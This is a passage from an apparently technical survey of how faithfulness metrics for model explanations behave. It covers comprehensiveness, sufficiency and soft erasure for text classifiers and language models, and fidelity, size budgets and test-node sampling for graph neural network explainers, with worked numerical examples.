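Dividing by $D$ causes trouble when $D$ is small. If the empty review had a probability of 0.94, $D$ would be 0.01, and a drop of only 0.005 would become a seemingly large 0.50. If the empty review had a probability of 0.95 or more, the formula would divide by zero or by a negative number, so an evaluator also has to say how they handle such texts.

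Published versions of normalised sufficiency differ in their reference input. Carton and colleagues delete tokens, so their reference is an input with no words. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use a sequence whose token vectors are all zero. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, give the same formula but describe the reference as an input with no tokens erased. That would make the denominator zero, so the wording is presumably a mistake. Many papers still report unnormalised sufficiency, where lower is better, so a sufficiency of 0.80 can be good or very bad depending on whether it is normalised.

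### Scores that depend on the model

An empty input gives one reference point, but the best attainable score also depends on how the model combines its inputs. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two small linear models whose correct explanations are known. Each model has four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model, and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other.

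Removing the first model's inputs in order of importance gives total drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.75. The second model's drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, and the second scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one input.

The best possible comprehensiveness score also depends on how inputs interact. It was 0.60 when either of two inputs was enough to produce part of the output, and 0.925 when the model needed both. On one real dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the best possible score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

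Edin and colleagues search for the removal orders that give the lowest and highest AOPC on each text, then rescale the scores so that those limits become 0 and 1. An exhaustive search is feasible only for very short texts, because $N$ tokens have $N!$ orders. For longer texts they use beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. Rescaling changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, and they count eleven earlier studies that compared models on the raw scores.

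Rescaling converts every score for a given model and text in the same way, so it can't change how explainers rank on that text. It can still change their ranking on a whole dataset, because it gives texts with a narrow range of possible scores more influence on the average.

### Scores for random explanations

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the tokens. On film reviews, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random rankings. But on FEVER, the classifier's attention weights, which control how it mixes information between tokens, had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random rankings. On e-SNLI, attention did worse than random rankings on sufficiency, where lower is better, scoring 0.583 compared with 0.487.

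Chrysostomou and Aletras made the random baseline central to their study. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model widely used for classification, on six sets of reviews, and tested each classifier on its own kind of review and on two others. In many cases faithfulness scores were higher on the unfamiliar reviews, although they had expected explanations to become less faithful there.

As an example, the table shows normalised comprehensiveness for the classifier trained on Yelp business reviews, averaged over four budgets from 2% to 50% of tokens. DeepLift scores tokens by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input. Scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

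| Test reviews | Random | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLift beats random by 0.04 in all three rows, so its score rises from 0.16 to 0.23 only because the classifier becomes easier to disturb.

Some methods sometimes scored below random explanations. When a classifier was trained on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and tested on grocery reviews, random explanations had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an explainer on unfamiliar data only if it scores above random. The same check is needed on familiar data, because DeepLift scored 0.15 and random explanations 0.20 when the classifier was both trained and tested on grocery reviews.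 Scaled attention was the only method that beat random in every comparison.

### Six metrics on real and random explanations

Chan and colleagues used the random baseline to test the metrics themselves. For each combination of dataset and model, they built 8,000 pairs of explanations, with both explanations in a pair covering the same text. One came from a real explainer, chosen at random from variants of LIME, word omission, gradients and Integrated Gradients, and the other had random scores. They define a metric's diagnosticity as how often it gave the real explanation the better score.

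Two of the six metrics were comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Two more were correlations between the tokens' importance and the model's probability. Monotonicity uses the probability as tokens are added from least to most important, and CORR uses the probability as important tokens are removed. The last two are based on changes in the predicted label. One is the fraction of tokens that the evaluator must remove, in order of importance, before the label changes, and the other is whether removing the top token changes it.

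The table averages the results over three datasets. The cost is the number of times the evaluator has to run the model for each explanation.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, convolutional network (%) | Average cost (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5.0 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87.1 |
| CORR | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87.1 |
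| Fraction of tokens before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Label change from the top token | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1.0 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they were the most accurate and needed little computation. Monotonicity was nearly as accurate but needed more computation. The last metric scores so low because removing one token rarely changes the label for either explanation, and a tie counts as a failure.

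Even the best metric scored the random explanation at least as well as the real one in almost a quarter of pairs. Some of these results may be due to the explainers rather than the metric, because Chan and colleagues assume, but cannot check, that a real explanation is more faithful than a random one. Either way, a difference in scores on a single text is weak evidence. Metrics can also give contradictory rankings for the same text. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME ranked first of four explainers by the fraction of tokens needed to change the label and last by sufficiency.

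### What removing a word does to a text

Removing a word can change a sentence's meaning. In the invented review "The plot is not bad, just slow", deleting "not" leaves "The plot is bad, just slow". The probability of "positive" would probably fall sharply, though partly because the new sentence is a complaint. Deletion also brings distant words together. If an explainer selects "Not" and "good" from "Not the best cast, but a good script", the classifier receives "Not good" in the sufficiency test.

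Edin and colleagues replace each removed token with a mask token, a placeholder used in the initial training of models like BERT. This keeps the remaining words in their original positions. The text generator GPT-2 has no mask token, so they substitute the token that marks the end of a text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the tokens' vectors with zeros. All of these methods produce inputs unlike ordinary text. With a 1% budget, the sufficiency test on a 100-token review contains one real token and 99 placeholders. One response is to retrain the model on such inputs.

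Tokens that are fragments of words cause another problem. If a model splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", an explainer may select only "un", and deleting it leaves "watchable". An evaluator can avoid this by adding up the scores of a word's fragments and removing the whole word, but this also changes the budget, since one word now uses three tokens.

### Erasing tokens in proportion to their scores

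Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not depend on how scores vary among the selected tokens. Two explainers that pick the same ten tokens get the same result, even if one gives them nearly equal scores and the other gives almost all of the total score to a single token. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes a soft erasure that uses every token's score.

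A token's vector typically contains several hundred numbers. For soft sufficiency, the evaluator keeps each of those numbers with a probability equal to the token's score and sets the rest to zero. For soft comprehensiveness, the probability of keeping a number is one minus the score:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(q_i), \qquad q_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{for sufficiency} \\ 1-a_i & \text{for comprehensiveness} \end{cases}$$

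Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $a_i$ is its score between 0 and 1, $e_i$ is a random vector of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. If a token has a score of 0.9 and a vector of 768 numbers, the sufficiency test keeps about 691 of them and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 77. The evaluator then applies the normalised formulas to the altered text, without choosing a budget.

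Zhao and Aletras checked the new metrics with the diagnosticity test on four datasets and five explainers. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. The improvement was consistent, but the values are low, given that a metric that ignored the explanations and never produced ties would score 0.5. Ties may partly explain this, since the formulas treat every rise in probability as zero.

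Soft erasure results also depend on how high an explainer's scores are overall. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that an explainer that assigns higher scores keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, so it can do better without finding better evidence. In the comprehensiveness test, the same explainer removes more of the text.

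Their solution is to raise all of an explainer's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $m$ is the number of tokens. In an invented text of three tokens, one explainer gives scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Another gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8. With a target of 0.5, the first explainer's scores stay as they are. The second needs an $\alpha$ of about 3.3, and its scores become roughly 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31. The tokens keep their order, and both explainers now keep the same expected amount of text. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for a range of targets and report the area under the resulting curve.

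### Current language models

A language model that generates text has no single predicted class whose probability can fall, so evaluators have to choose what to measure. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses the probability of the correct next token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the model's response in advance and scores explanations of that response with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two other metrics. It covers six models but only seven prompts.

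Huang and Chan compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.80 and 0.20, the distance is about 0.10. Huang and Chan divide by the distance for an input of zeros, much as Carton and colleagues divide by the null difference.

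The Grad-ELLM paper compares its new explainer with several others on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, two families of openly available models. Grad-ELLM did well on comprehensiveness at matched levels of erasure, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

Other papers report clearer wins. *DePass* (2025) presents an explainer that beat its rivals on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency with Qwen-2-7B, and reports good results on smaller Qwen and Llama models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) adds a graph to existing token-scoring methods. This approach won all 40 comparisons on two datasets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. These comparisons used two other metrics, which track the probability of the original output as the evaluator removes important tokens.

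In all three papers, the explainer's designers also ran the evaluation, and the measures differ, so the results don't provide a common ranking. A count of 40 wins out of 40 also doesn't show how large the differences were.

Removal tests are harder to interpret when the model can answer from what it learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests explanations of generated biographies by removing whole sentences from the prompt, having the model write again, and checking whether the new text still supports the original statement. The model can often write something plausible without the removed sentences, even if it used them the first time. The choice of output measure also matters, because explainers that look for matching words do better when the evaluator compares texts by cosine similarity. The paper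 also counts lower comprehensiveness as better, the opposite of the definition in *ERASER*.

### Past events on a temporal graph

A temporal graph is a sequence of dated interactions, such as purchases that link buyers to shops. A model predicts whether an interaction will happen, and the earlier events that can influence the prediction serve as the computation graph. T-GNNExplainer (2023) searches for a small set of those events. It and its successor TempME report fidelity at different levels of sparsity.

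Their fidelity is the model's score for the interaction given only the selected events, minus its score given the full history. The sign is reversed if the model predicted that the interaction wouldn't happen. This is close to the negative of the signed Fid−, so higher is better. Their sparsity is the share of events kept, which is one minus the sparsity used for static graphs.

In an invented example, a buyer has 20 past purchases, and the model's score for a new purchase is 2.0. With only four selected purchases, the score is 1.7. Fidelity is the change in score, −0.3. Sparsity is 0.20 by this definition (the share of purchases selected) or 0.80 by the usual one (the share left out). The score is a logit, an unbounded number that the model converts into a probability. The two scores correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.85, so a drop of 0.3 in the logit lowers the probability by only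 about 0.03.

Deleting an event also changes the time gaps in the sequence. Suppose the buyer made purchases on days 1 and 29, and the model is predicting a purchase on day 30. Without the purchase on day 29, the last purchase was 29 days ago instead of one. If the model uses the time since the last event, its prediction may change because of the longer gap as well as the missing purchase. Keeping the event's date and blanking its other features would preserve the one-day gap, but it would also leave part of the explanation in the input.

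Some temporal models keep a running memory for each node and update it with every event. If the evaluator deletes the purchase on day 1 but reuses the memory stored on day 29, the deleted purchase still affects the prediction. To remove its effect, the evaluator has to rebuild the memory by replaying the later events without that purchase. This takes far more computation than the single extra run that a deletion needs on a static graph.

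## How does the size budget change which explainer wins?

Fidelity does not penalize large explanations, so an explainer can score well by selecting everything. If the explanation is the whole graph, keeping only the explanation changes nothing, and Fid− is exactly 0. Removing it leaves no edges, which usually makes Fid+ large. Suppose the model gives the invented molecule's predicted class a probability of 0.20 once all 20 bonds are gone. Selecting every bond then gives a Fid+ of 0.70, a Fid− of 0 and a characterization score of 0.82. This is higher than the 0.72 for the five bonds of the ring, but a chemist learns nothing from an explanation that includes every bond. Similarly, selecting every word of a text gives a perfect sufficiency of 0.

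Zhang and colleagues observe that adding nodes to an explanation "generally" improves both fidelities, but there are two common exceptions. Some edges are evidence against the predicted class, so deleting them along with the rest of the explanation can raise that class's probability again and lower Fid+. And if the model predicts the same class for a graph with no edges, selecting every edge gives a label-counting Fid+ of 0.

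An evaluator can deal with this by limiting the size and asking for the best fidelity, or by requiring a certain fidelity and asking for the smallest size:

$$\max_{S \subseteq G} \mathrm{Fid}(S)\ \ \text{with}\ \ |S| \le B \qquad\qquad \min_{S \subseteq G} |S|\ \ \text{with}\ \ \hat{y}(S) = \hat{y}(G)$$

The limit $B$ is the size budget. Kosan and colleagues use the second form to define a factual explanation, but most published comparisons, including theirs, score explainers at given sizes.

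### Three rules for setting the size

Amara and colleagues describe three rules for cutting down a soft mask. The sparsity rule keeps the highest-scoring edges, up to a fixed share of the total. The threshold rule keeps every edge that scores above a cut-off. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges. The table shows each rule applied to two invented computation graphs.

| Rule | Graph with 20 edges | Graph with 400 edges | What the size depends on |
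|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity 0.7 | 6 edges | 120 edges | The graph |
| Threshold 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 20 | Anything from 0 to 400 | The explainer's scores |
| Top 10 | 10 edges (sparsity 0.50) | 10 edges (sparsity 0.975) | Only the chosen $k$ |

The threshold rule is the least suitable for comparing explainers, because explainers score edges on different scales. In the invented citation example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the two edges with weights of 0.95 and 0.90. An explainer that halves all eight weights ranks the edges identically, but its highest weight is 0.475, so the same threshold keeps nothing. Dividing each explainer's scores by its highest score would fix this case, but it wouldn't help when one explainer gives dozens of edges almost the same score and another gives high scores to only two or three.

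Amara and colleagues chose top-k because it is the only one of the three methods that caps the number of edges for every graph and explainer, and people can't follow an explanation with too many parts. They tested budgets of 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50 and 100 edges. However, their overall ranking of explainers, in which Saliency comes first, and their decision tree for choosing an explainer use only the ten-edge results. They picked ten edges as enough to be informative but few enough to read, which is sensible, but the ranking only covers explanations of that size.

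### Ten edges on two different graphs

Even a fixed number of edges can be large for one dataset and small for another. The table compares Cora with Squirrel, the dense graph of Wikipedia pages. The last three rows are calculated from the first two.

| | Cora | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 5,201 |
| Edges | 5,429 | 217,073 |
| Average links per node | 4 | 83 |
| Sparsity of ten edges, out of the whole graph | 0.998 | 0.99995 |
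| Edges left at sparsity 0.7, out of the whole graph | 1,629 | 65,122 |

An average Cora paper has four links, so an explainer with a budget of ten can select all of them and six more further out. Deleting that explanation cuts the paper off from the rest of the graph. On an average Squirrel page, ten edges are only about an eighth of the direct links, and the model still receives messages through the other seventy or so. If every explainer has a low Fid+ on Squirrel, the budget may be the reason. (The opposite problem, a neighbourhood with fewer edges than the budget, depends on which test nodes the evaluator chooses.)

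The last row of the table shows why a sparsity budget needs a stated denominator. Suppose a target in Cora has a computation graph of 50 edges, and an evaluator requires a sparsity of 0.80. An explainer may select ten edges if sparsity is calculated over the computation graph, but 1,086 if it is calculated over the whole of Cora. In the second case, the explainer could select the entire computation graph and still meet the limit. *GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dividing by the number of edges in the target's computation graph.

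FlowX removes edges from single layers of the network, so its sparsity has a different denominator. Gui and colleagues count 50 edges in a two-layer network as 100 layer edges. An explanation of ten layer edges therefore has a sparsity of 0.90. An explanation of ten ordinary edges still has a sparsity of 0.80, because deleting an ordinary edge removes one layer edge from each layer.

### Edges counted twice and sizes rounded down

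Graph software often stores an undirected link as two directed edges. A budget of ten directed edges can then cover anything from five complete links to one direction each of ten links. In the second case, deleting the explanation leaves the reverse edges in place, and messages still pass along them. Amara and colleagues therefore distinguish a directed top-k rule from an undirected one that counts each link once.

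The same double counting can appear in published statistics. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset table, MUTAG molecules average 17.93 atoms and 19.79 edges, while molecules in BACE, another chemical dataset, average 34.01 atoms and 73.72 edges. No ordinary molecule with 34 atoms has 74 bonds, so the BACE figure almost certainly counts each bond twice. This doesn't affect their scores, because their explanations consist of nodes, but anyone who used the table to convert a number of bonds into a sparsity would get the wrong answer for BACE.

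Rounding matters more on small graphs. To set an explanation's size, Zhang and colleagues multiply the number of nodes by the share to keep and round down. They test eight sparsity levels, from 0.50 to 0.85 in steps of 0.05. In GraphSST2, one of their datasets, each graph is a sentence from a film review with its words as nodes, and the average sentence has only nine or ten words. For a nine-word sentence, the eight levels produce explanations of 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 words, so there are only four different sizes. For a six-word sentence, the strictest level keeps 0.9 of a word, which rounds down to an empty explanation. A difference of one word is large in sentences this short, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee exact sparsities and that these vary slightly between explainers.

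### How two explainers can swap places

The invented scores below show Fid+ for two explainers and for random explanations of the same size, on computation graphs of 80 edges.

| Edges selected | Explainer A | Explainer B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

A is far ahead at five edges, but B is clearly ahead at 20. A might simply score edges one at a time, as Occlusion does, and so miss groups of interchangeable edges. B might find those groups but trail at five edges because deleting part of a group has little effect until most of it is gone. A researcher who tested only one of these budgets would recommend whichever explainer was ahead there.

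Random explanations also score higher as the budget grows, because deleting more of the graph changes the model's prediction more. A's score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, but its lead over random explanations shrinks from 0.38 to 0.22. Higher fidelity at a larger budget is therefore not evidence that the additional edges were well chosen.

### What unmatched sizes can still show

Some papers report both fidelity and sparsity but don't compare methods at the same explanation size. Xian and colleagues do this when they compare GISExplainer, which builds a connected explanation edge by edge, with earlier methods. On Cora with a graph convolutional network, PGM-Explainer, which fits a probabilistic model to randomly altered inputs, had a Fid+ of 12.2 points at a sparsity of 26%. SubgraphX had 9.2 points at a sparsity of 91%. PGM-Explainer scored higher, but the evaluator deleted about 74% of the edges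 for it and 9% for SubgraphX, so we can't tell from these scores which method ranks edges better.

GISExplainer had a fidelity of 18.2 points at a sparsity of 85%. It beat PGM-Explainer on both measures, so matching the sizes would probably not reverse that result. It also had higher fidelity than SubgraphX, but its explanations were 1.6 times as large, containing about 15% of the edges. The same was true on PubMed, while on CiteSeer, another citation network, GISExplainer beat SubgraphX on both measures. Xian and colleagues also compared the methods on the real datasets at several matched sparsity levels and report that GISExplainer stayed ahead, which is better evidence for their method than the tables with unmatched sizes.

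### Curves and their summaries

Plotting fidelity against explanation size for every explainer loses the least information. Kosan and colleagues add edges from the highest score down and plot the share of predictions that the explanation alone preserves. No explainer leads on all their datasets. Readers can look up the size they care about and see where the curves cross. But twelve explainers on ten datasets, with two fidelity measures each, produce 240 curves, so most authors summarize them.

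The same curves can produce different winners depending on how they are summarized. The next table summarizes the invented curves for A and B, with each area divided by the width of its range to give an average.

| Summary of Fid+ | Explainer A | Explainer B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10 edges | 0.45 | 0.35 | A |
| At 20 edges | 0.48 | 0.60 | B |
| Average of the four budgets | 0.46 | 0.44 | A |
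| Area from 5 to 20 edges | 0.45 | 0.40 | A |
| Area from 5 to 40 edges | 0.47 | 0.53 | B |
| Best of the four budgets | 0.50 | 0.65 | B |

The average over the four budgets favours A because three of them are at 20 edges or fewer. The area under the curve from 5 to 40 edges favours B because it weights each additional edge equally, and more than half the range lies between 20 and 40. Neither calculation is wrong. An area under a curve is a weighted average over sizes, and the evaluator chooses the weights by choosing the range and spacing.

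The sparsity ranges in published work often include explanations too large for anyone to read. Li, Yang and colleagues average fidelity over sparsities from 0.50 to 0.95. In a computation graph of 400 edges, that range covers explanations of 200 edges down to 20. On that graph, the average would leave out the best results of an explainer that was excellent at ten edges and mediocre at larger sizes.

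Comparing each explainer's best score is riskier, because the explanations no longer have the same size. With plain Fid+, the best score will usually come from the largest explanation allowed. The size penalty in H-Fidelity, which Zhang and colleagues use for their best scores, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If Fid− is 0 at every size for both A and B, and their formula is applied to edges instead of nodes, A's best H-Fidelity is 0.582, at ten edges, and B's is 0.592, at 20. A table of best scores would put B first, but someone who can read only ten edges should choose A, because B scores 0.566 at that size.

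If two explainers are equally good on average, comparing their best scores also tends to favour the one whose scores fluctuate more between sizes. The range of sizes can also differ between explainers. Because GraphSVX tends to return sparse explanations on some datasets, Zhang and colleagues took most of its eight levels from the sparser end. Their appendix plots the full curves, so readers can check whether the best scores are typical.

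### Fixing the quality instead of the size

Li, Yang and colleagues reverse the procedure by setting a level of quality and measuring how small each explanation can be. Their measure of quality, explanation confidence, compares the predicted class's probability on the full graph with its probability on the explanation alone:

$$\mathrm{EC} = 1 - \frac{|f(G)_c - f(S)_c|}{f(G)_c}$$

The ring in the invented molecule has an EC of 1 − 0.10/0.90, or 0.89. For each target, the method records the highest sparsity at which the explanation reaches an EC of 0.50, and repeats this for higher EC thresholds in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95. It then averages the sparsities over the targets. Selecting the whole graph no longer helps, because its EC is 1 but its sparsity is 0.

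Changing how explanation size is fixed can change which explainer wins. One test on Cora, with a 64-layer network, compared GNNExplainer with GraphMask, which learns separately for each layer which edges the network can do without. At fixed sparsities, GNNExplainer did better: using only the explanation raised the network's accuracy by 0.02 for GNNExplainer and lowered it by 0.16 for GraphMask. With fixed EC, Li, Yang and colleagues report that GraphMask consistently did better than the other explainers. Both tests measure what the model does with the explanation alone, but they also differ in metric, since the first uses accuracy against the true labels and the second uses the probability of the predicted class.

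Fixing EC has its own weaknesses. It measures only whether an explanation is sufficient, so an explainer can do well by finding just one of two interchangeable nitro groups. If a model classifies a paper mostly by the paper's own words, an explanation with no edges may already reach an EC of 0.95. Every explainer then has a sparsity of 1 on that paper, so the test can't distinguish them. An explainer can also benefit from luck in the search. If three edges happen to reproduce the probability and eight don't, the explainer gets the higher sparsity of the three.

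EC can be negative when there are more than two classes, although Li, Yang and colleagues describe it as always lying between 0 and 1. Cora has seven classes, so the predicted class can have a probability of only 0.30 on the full graph. If its probability on the explanation is 0.90, EC is 1 − 0.60/0.30, or −1.

### Relative and absolute budgets

Li, Yang and colleagues reversed the procedure partly because they objected to relative budgets. At a sparsity of 50%, a node with a large neighbourhood may keep its prediction, while a node with a small one may not. They conclude that comparing fidelity across targets at the same sparsity is unfair. Averaging fidelity over all targets at one sparsity has the same problem.

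The objection also applies to absolute budgets, except that they change small computation graphs the most. Deleting ten edges removes half of a 20-edge graph but only 2.5% of a 400-edge one, so an average at a budget of ten combines a drastic change to the first target with a slight change to the second.

Whether an absolute or a relative budget suits a task depends partly on how the evidence grows with the graph. A nitro group has three atoms regardless of the molecule's size. If the model relies on it, an absolute budget is natural, and a sparsity of 0.7 would force an explainer to add dozens of irrelevant atoms in a 200-atom molecule. In other tasks, the evidence is spread across the graph. Suppose a model assigns a web page to the class that most of its 400 neighbours belong to. If the majority is large, removing any ten edges can't change the prediction, so a perfect explainer gets a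 label-counting Fid+ of 0, the same as a random one. A relative budget at least gives a good explainer a chance to score higher than a random one.

The main argument for absolute budgets is that a reader who can take in only ten edges of a small graph can't take in 120 edges of a larger one. Absolute budgets are also more practical for very large graphs. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) explains predictions on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities such as people and places. The explanations are orders of magnitude smaller than the graph, so nearly all of them would have a sparsity that rounds to 1. The paper instead gives every explainer the same maximum number of edges and measures how well the model finds the missing entity from those edges alone. It also varies the maximum to check whether the ranking is stable, which matters for either kind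 of budget.

### Explainers that do not rank edges

All these rules require an explainer to score every edge, so that an evaluator can cut the list anywhere. SubgraphX returns a connected subgraph whose edges have no individual scores, so an evaluator who wants a smaller explanation has to run the search again with a lower limit. The edge counts may still not match those of other explainers, because SubgraphX prunes nodes, and a connected subgraph of six nodes can have anywhere from five to 15 edges.

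An explainer that must select connected nodes may also have to use part of its size budget on unimportant ones. Zhang and colleagues show this on a negative film review from GraphSST2, in which two groups of important words lie apart in the sentence's graph. SubgraphX would have to add at least three neutral words to include "lameness", while GStarX can select the important words alone. For the same reason, SubgraphX found only one of the two nitro groups in a molecule. At a matched size, the connectivity requirement is a disadvantage whenever the evidence lies in separate places. When the evidence is in one place, the requirement can help by ruling out scattered selections. On BA2Motifs, a synthetic dataset in which a single five-node motif determines the label, SubgraphX had a higher H-Fidelity than GStarX, 0.605 to 0.582.

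Whether this disadvantage is unfair depends on what the explanation is for. Xian and colleagues consider disconnected explanations counterintuitive and at odds with how messages travel through the network. Kubo and colleagues want connected explanations because they give people a coherent chain of reasoning. Fidelity does not measure either benefit. Users who need connected explanations should compare only explainers that produce them. GISExplainer is easier to include in this comparison than SubgraphX because it adds one connected edge at a time, so an evaluator can stop it at any size.

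Other explainers return very few edges. If an explainer gives three edges a positive weight and all the others zero, a top-10 rule must add seven of the edges tied at zero. Software that fills the list will take them in the order it stores them, so the fidelity will partly reflect that order. Amara and colleagues include only edges with a positive weight when they convert a mask to a hard one, so this explainer would keep its three edges. The budget is then a maximum instead of a common size, and the explainer's Fid+ for three edges is compared with every other explainer's Fid+ for ten.

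Trimming an explanation to fit the size budget can be worse than padding it. Suppose a model recognizes a ring of six edges, and an explainer returns exactly those six. A budget of five breaks the ring, so the explanation may no longer reproduce the prediction, even though the explainer found the right edges.

Explainers that score every edge can also work best at a particular size. The size penalties in GNNExplainer and PGExplainer push most weights towards zero. The order of the edges near zero may then be close to arbitrary, and a budget of 50 edges mainly tests that part of the ranking.

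An evaluator can avoid filling and cutting by letting the explainer that returns sets determine the size for each target. If it returns six edges for one node and 14 for another, every explainer that ranks edges is scored on its top six for the first and its top 14 for the second. This favours the explainer that determines the sizes, because the others might have done better with a different number of edges. If one of the others still wins, the size budget can't be the reason.

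## How do the choice and number of test nodes change the scores?

A fidelity score is an average over targets, so it depends on which targets the evaluator picked. Most evaluators use a sample because many explainers are slow. Xian and colleagues report that GISExplainer took 3,154 seconds to explain five nodes of Cora, or more than ten minutes per node. At that speed, the 1,000 nodes in Cora's usual test set would take about a week. Kosan and colleagues needed about 26.5 hours to explain 435 of the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity with SubgraphX, so the whole dataset would have taken about 11 days.

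Other explainers are fast enough to cover every node. In *Measuring What Matters*, a comparison of eight explainers, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) timed Saliency at about 0.01 seconds per node and GNNExplainer at 0.87. But explainers should be scored on the same targets, so the slowest one tends to determine the sample size. Kosan and colleagues made an exception for SubgraphX, scoring it only on the test graphs and the other factual explainers on the whole dataset. They warn that this may bias the results.

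### How many targets studies use

In the thesis *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, which includes the work on CF-GNNExplainer, Lučić (2022) notes that people typically explain only part of a dataset. The table shows what five studies did.

| Study | Targets | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | 20 nodes per dataset | The "top 20 nodes in the test set" |
| Amara and colleagues | 100 nodes per dataset | Test nodes; only motif nodes on synthetic graphs, only correctly classified frauds on eBay |
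| Nerini and colleagues | 100 nodes or edges per task and dataset | The same targets for every model and explainer |
| Kosan and colleagues | All graphs (test graphs for SubgraphX) | No sampling within those sets |
| Lučić | Nodes of three synthetic graphs | For accuracy, only nodes that the model placed in a motif |

The "top 20" test nodes could be the first 20 in the dataset's order or the 20 with the most confident predictions, and these could give quite different scores. Using 100 targets was still normal in 2026. Nerini and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 for a first assessment and at least 200 before using an explainer in production.

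### Motif nodes, rare classes and confident predictions

Synthetic graphs such as BA-House consist of a random base graph with small motifs attached. BA-House has 300 base nodes and 80 five-node houses. Amara and colleagues explain only the motif nodes. This makes sense for accuracy, because base nodes have no ground-truth explanation. For fidelity, it leaves out the nodes whose label means that a motif is absent. Fid+ is likely to be lower on these nodes, because deleting edges rarely creates a motif. If an explainer has a Fid+ of 0.80 on motif nodes and 0.10 on base nodes, its score on a random sample of the whole graph is about 0.50 instead of 0.80.

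Scores can differ even between nodes of the same motif. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, a similar graph in which the model must tell apart the top, shoulder and bottom nodes of each house. Keeping only the selected edges, with the size parameter set to six, changed the prediction for 66% of top nodes but for 19% of targets in the dataset overall (label-counting Fid− scores of 0.66 and 0.19). Top nodes had the worst fidelity even though their explanations contained the most of the true motif (65% of its edges, compared with 51% for shoulder nodes and 57% for bottom nodes).

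A house has one top node, two shoulders and two bottom nodes. If the 19% refers to house nodes in those proportions, the combined rate for the shoulder and bottom nodes must be about 7%. An evaluator who balanced the classes by testing equal numbers of top, shoulder and bottom nodes would then get a Fid− of 0.27 instead of 0.19 with the same model and explainer.

Balancing the classes is hard to avoid when one of them is rare. Only 1.48% of the transactions in the eBay graph are fraudulent, so a random sample of 100 would contain one or two frauds. Sampling only frauds provides enough of them, but the ranking then applies only to frauds. Restricting the sample to frauds that the model caught also leaves out the ones it missed, which an investigator may most want to understand.

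The model's confidence in its predictions for the test nodes also affects the scores. Uncertain predictions change class more easily, so a sample of uncertain nodes raises every explainer's score on the label-counting version of Fid+. A sample of confident nodes leaves more room for large drops in probability.

A node's degree (its number of links) also affects the scores, because a fixed number of deletions cuts off some nodes completely and leaves others with most of their links. Nerini and colleagues delete edges in order of importance and count how many deletions it takes to change the prediction, up to 100. They advise repeating this measurement on one's own data because the count varies with node degree.

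### Neighbourhoods that fit inside the budget

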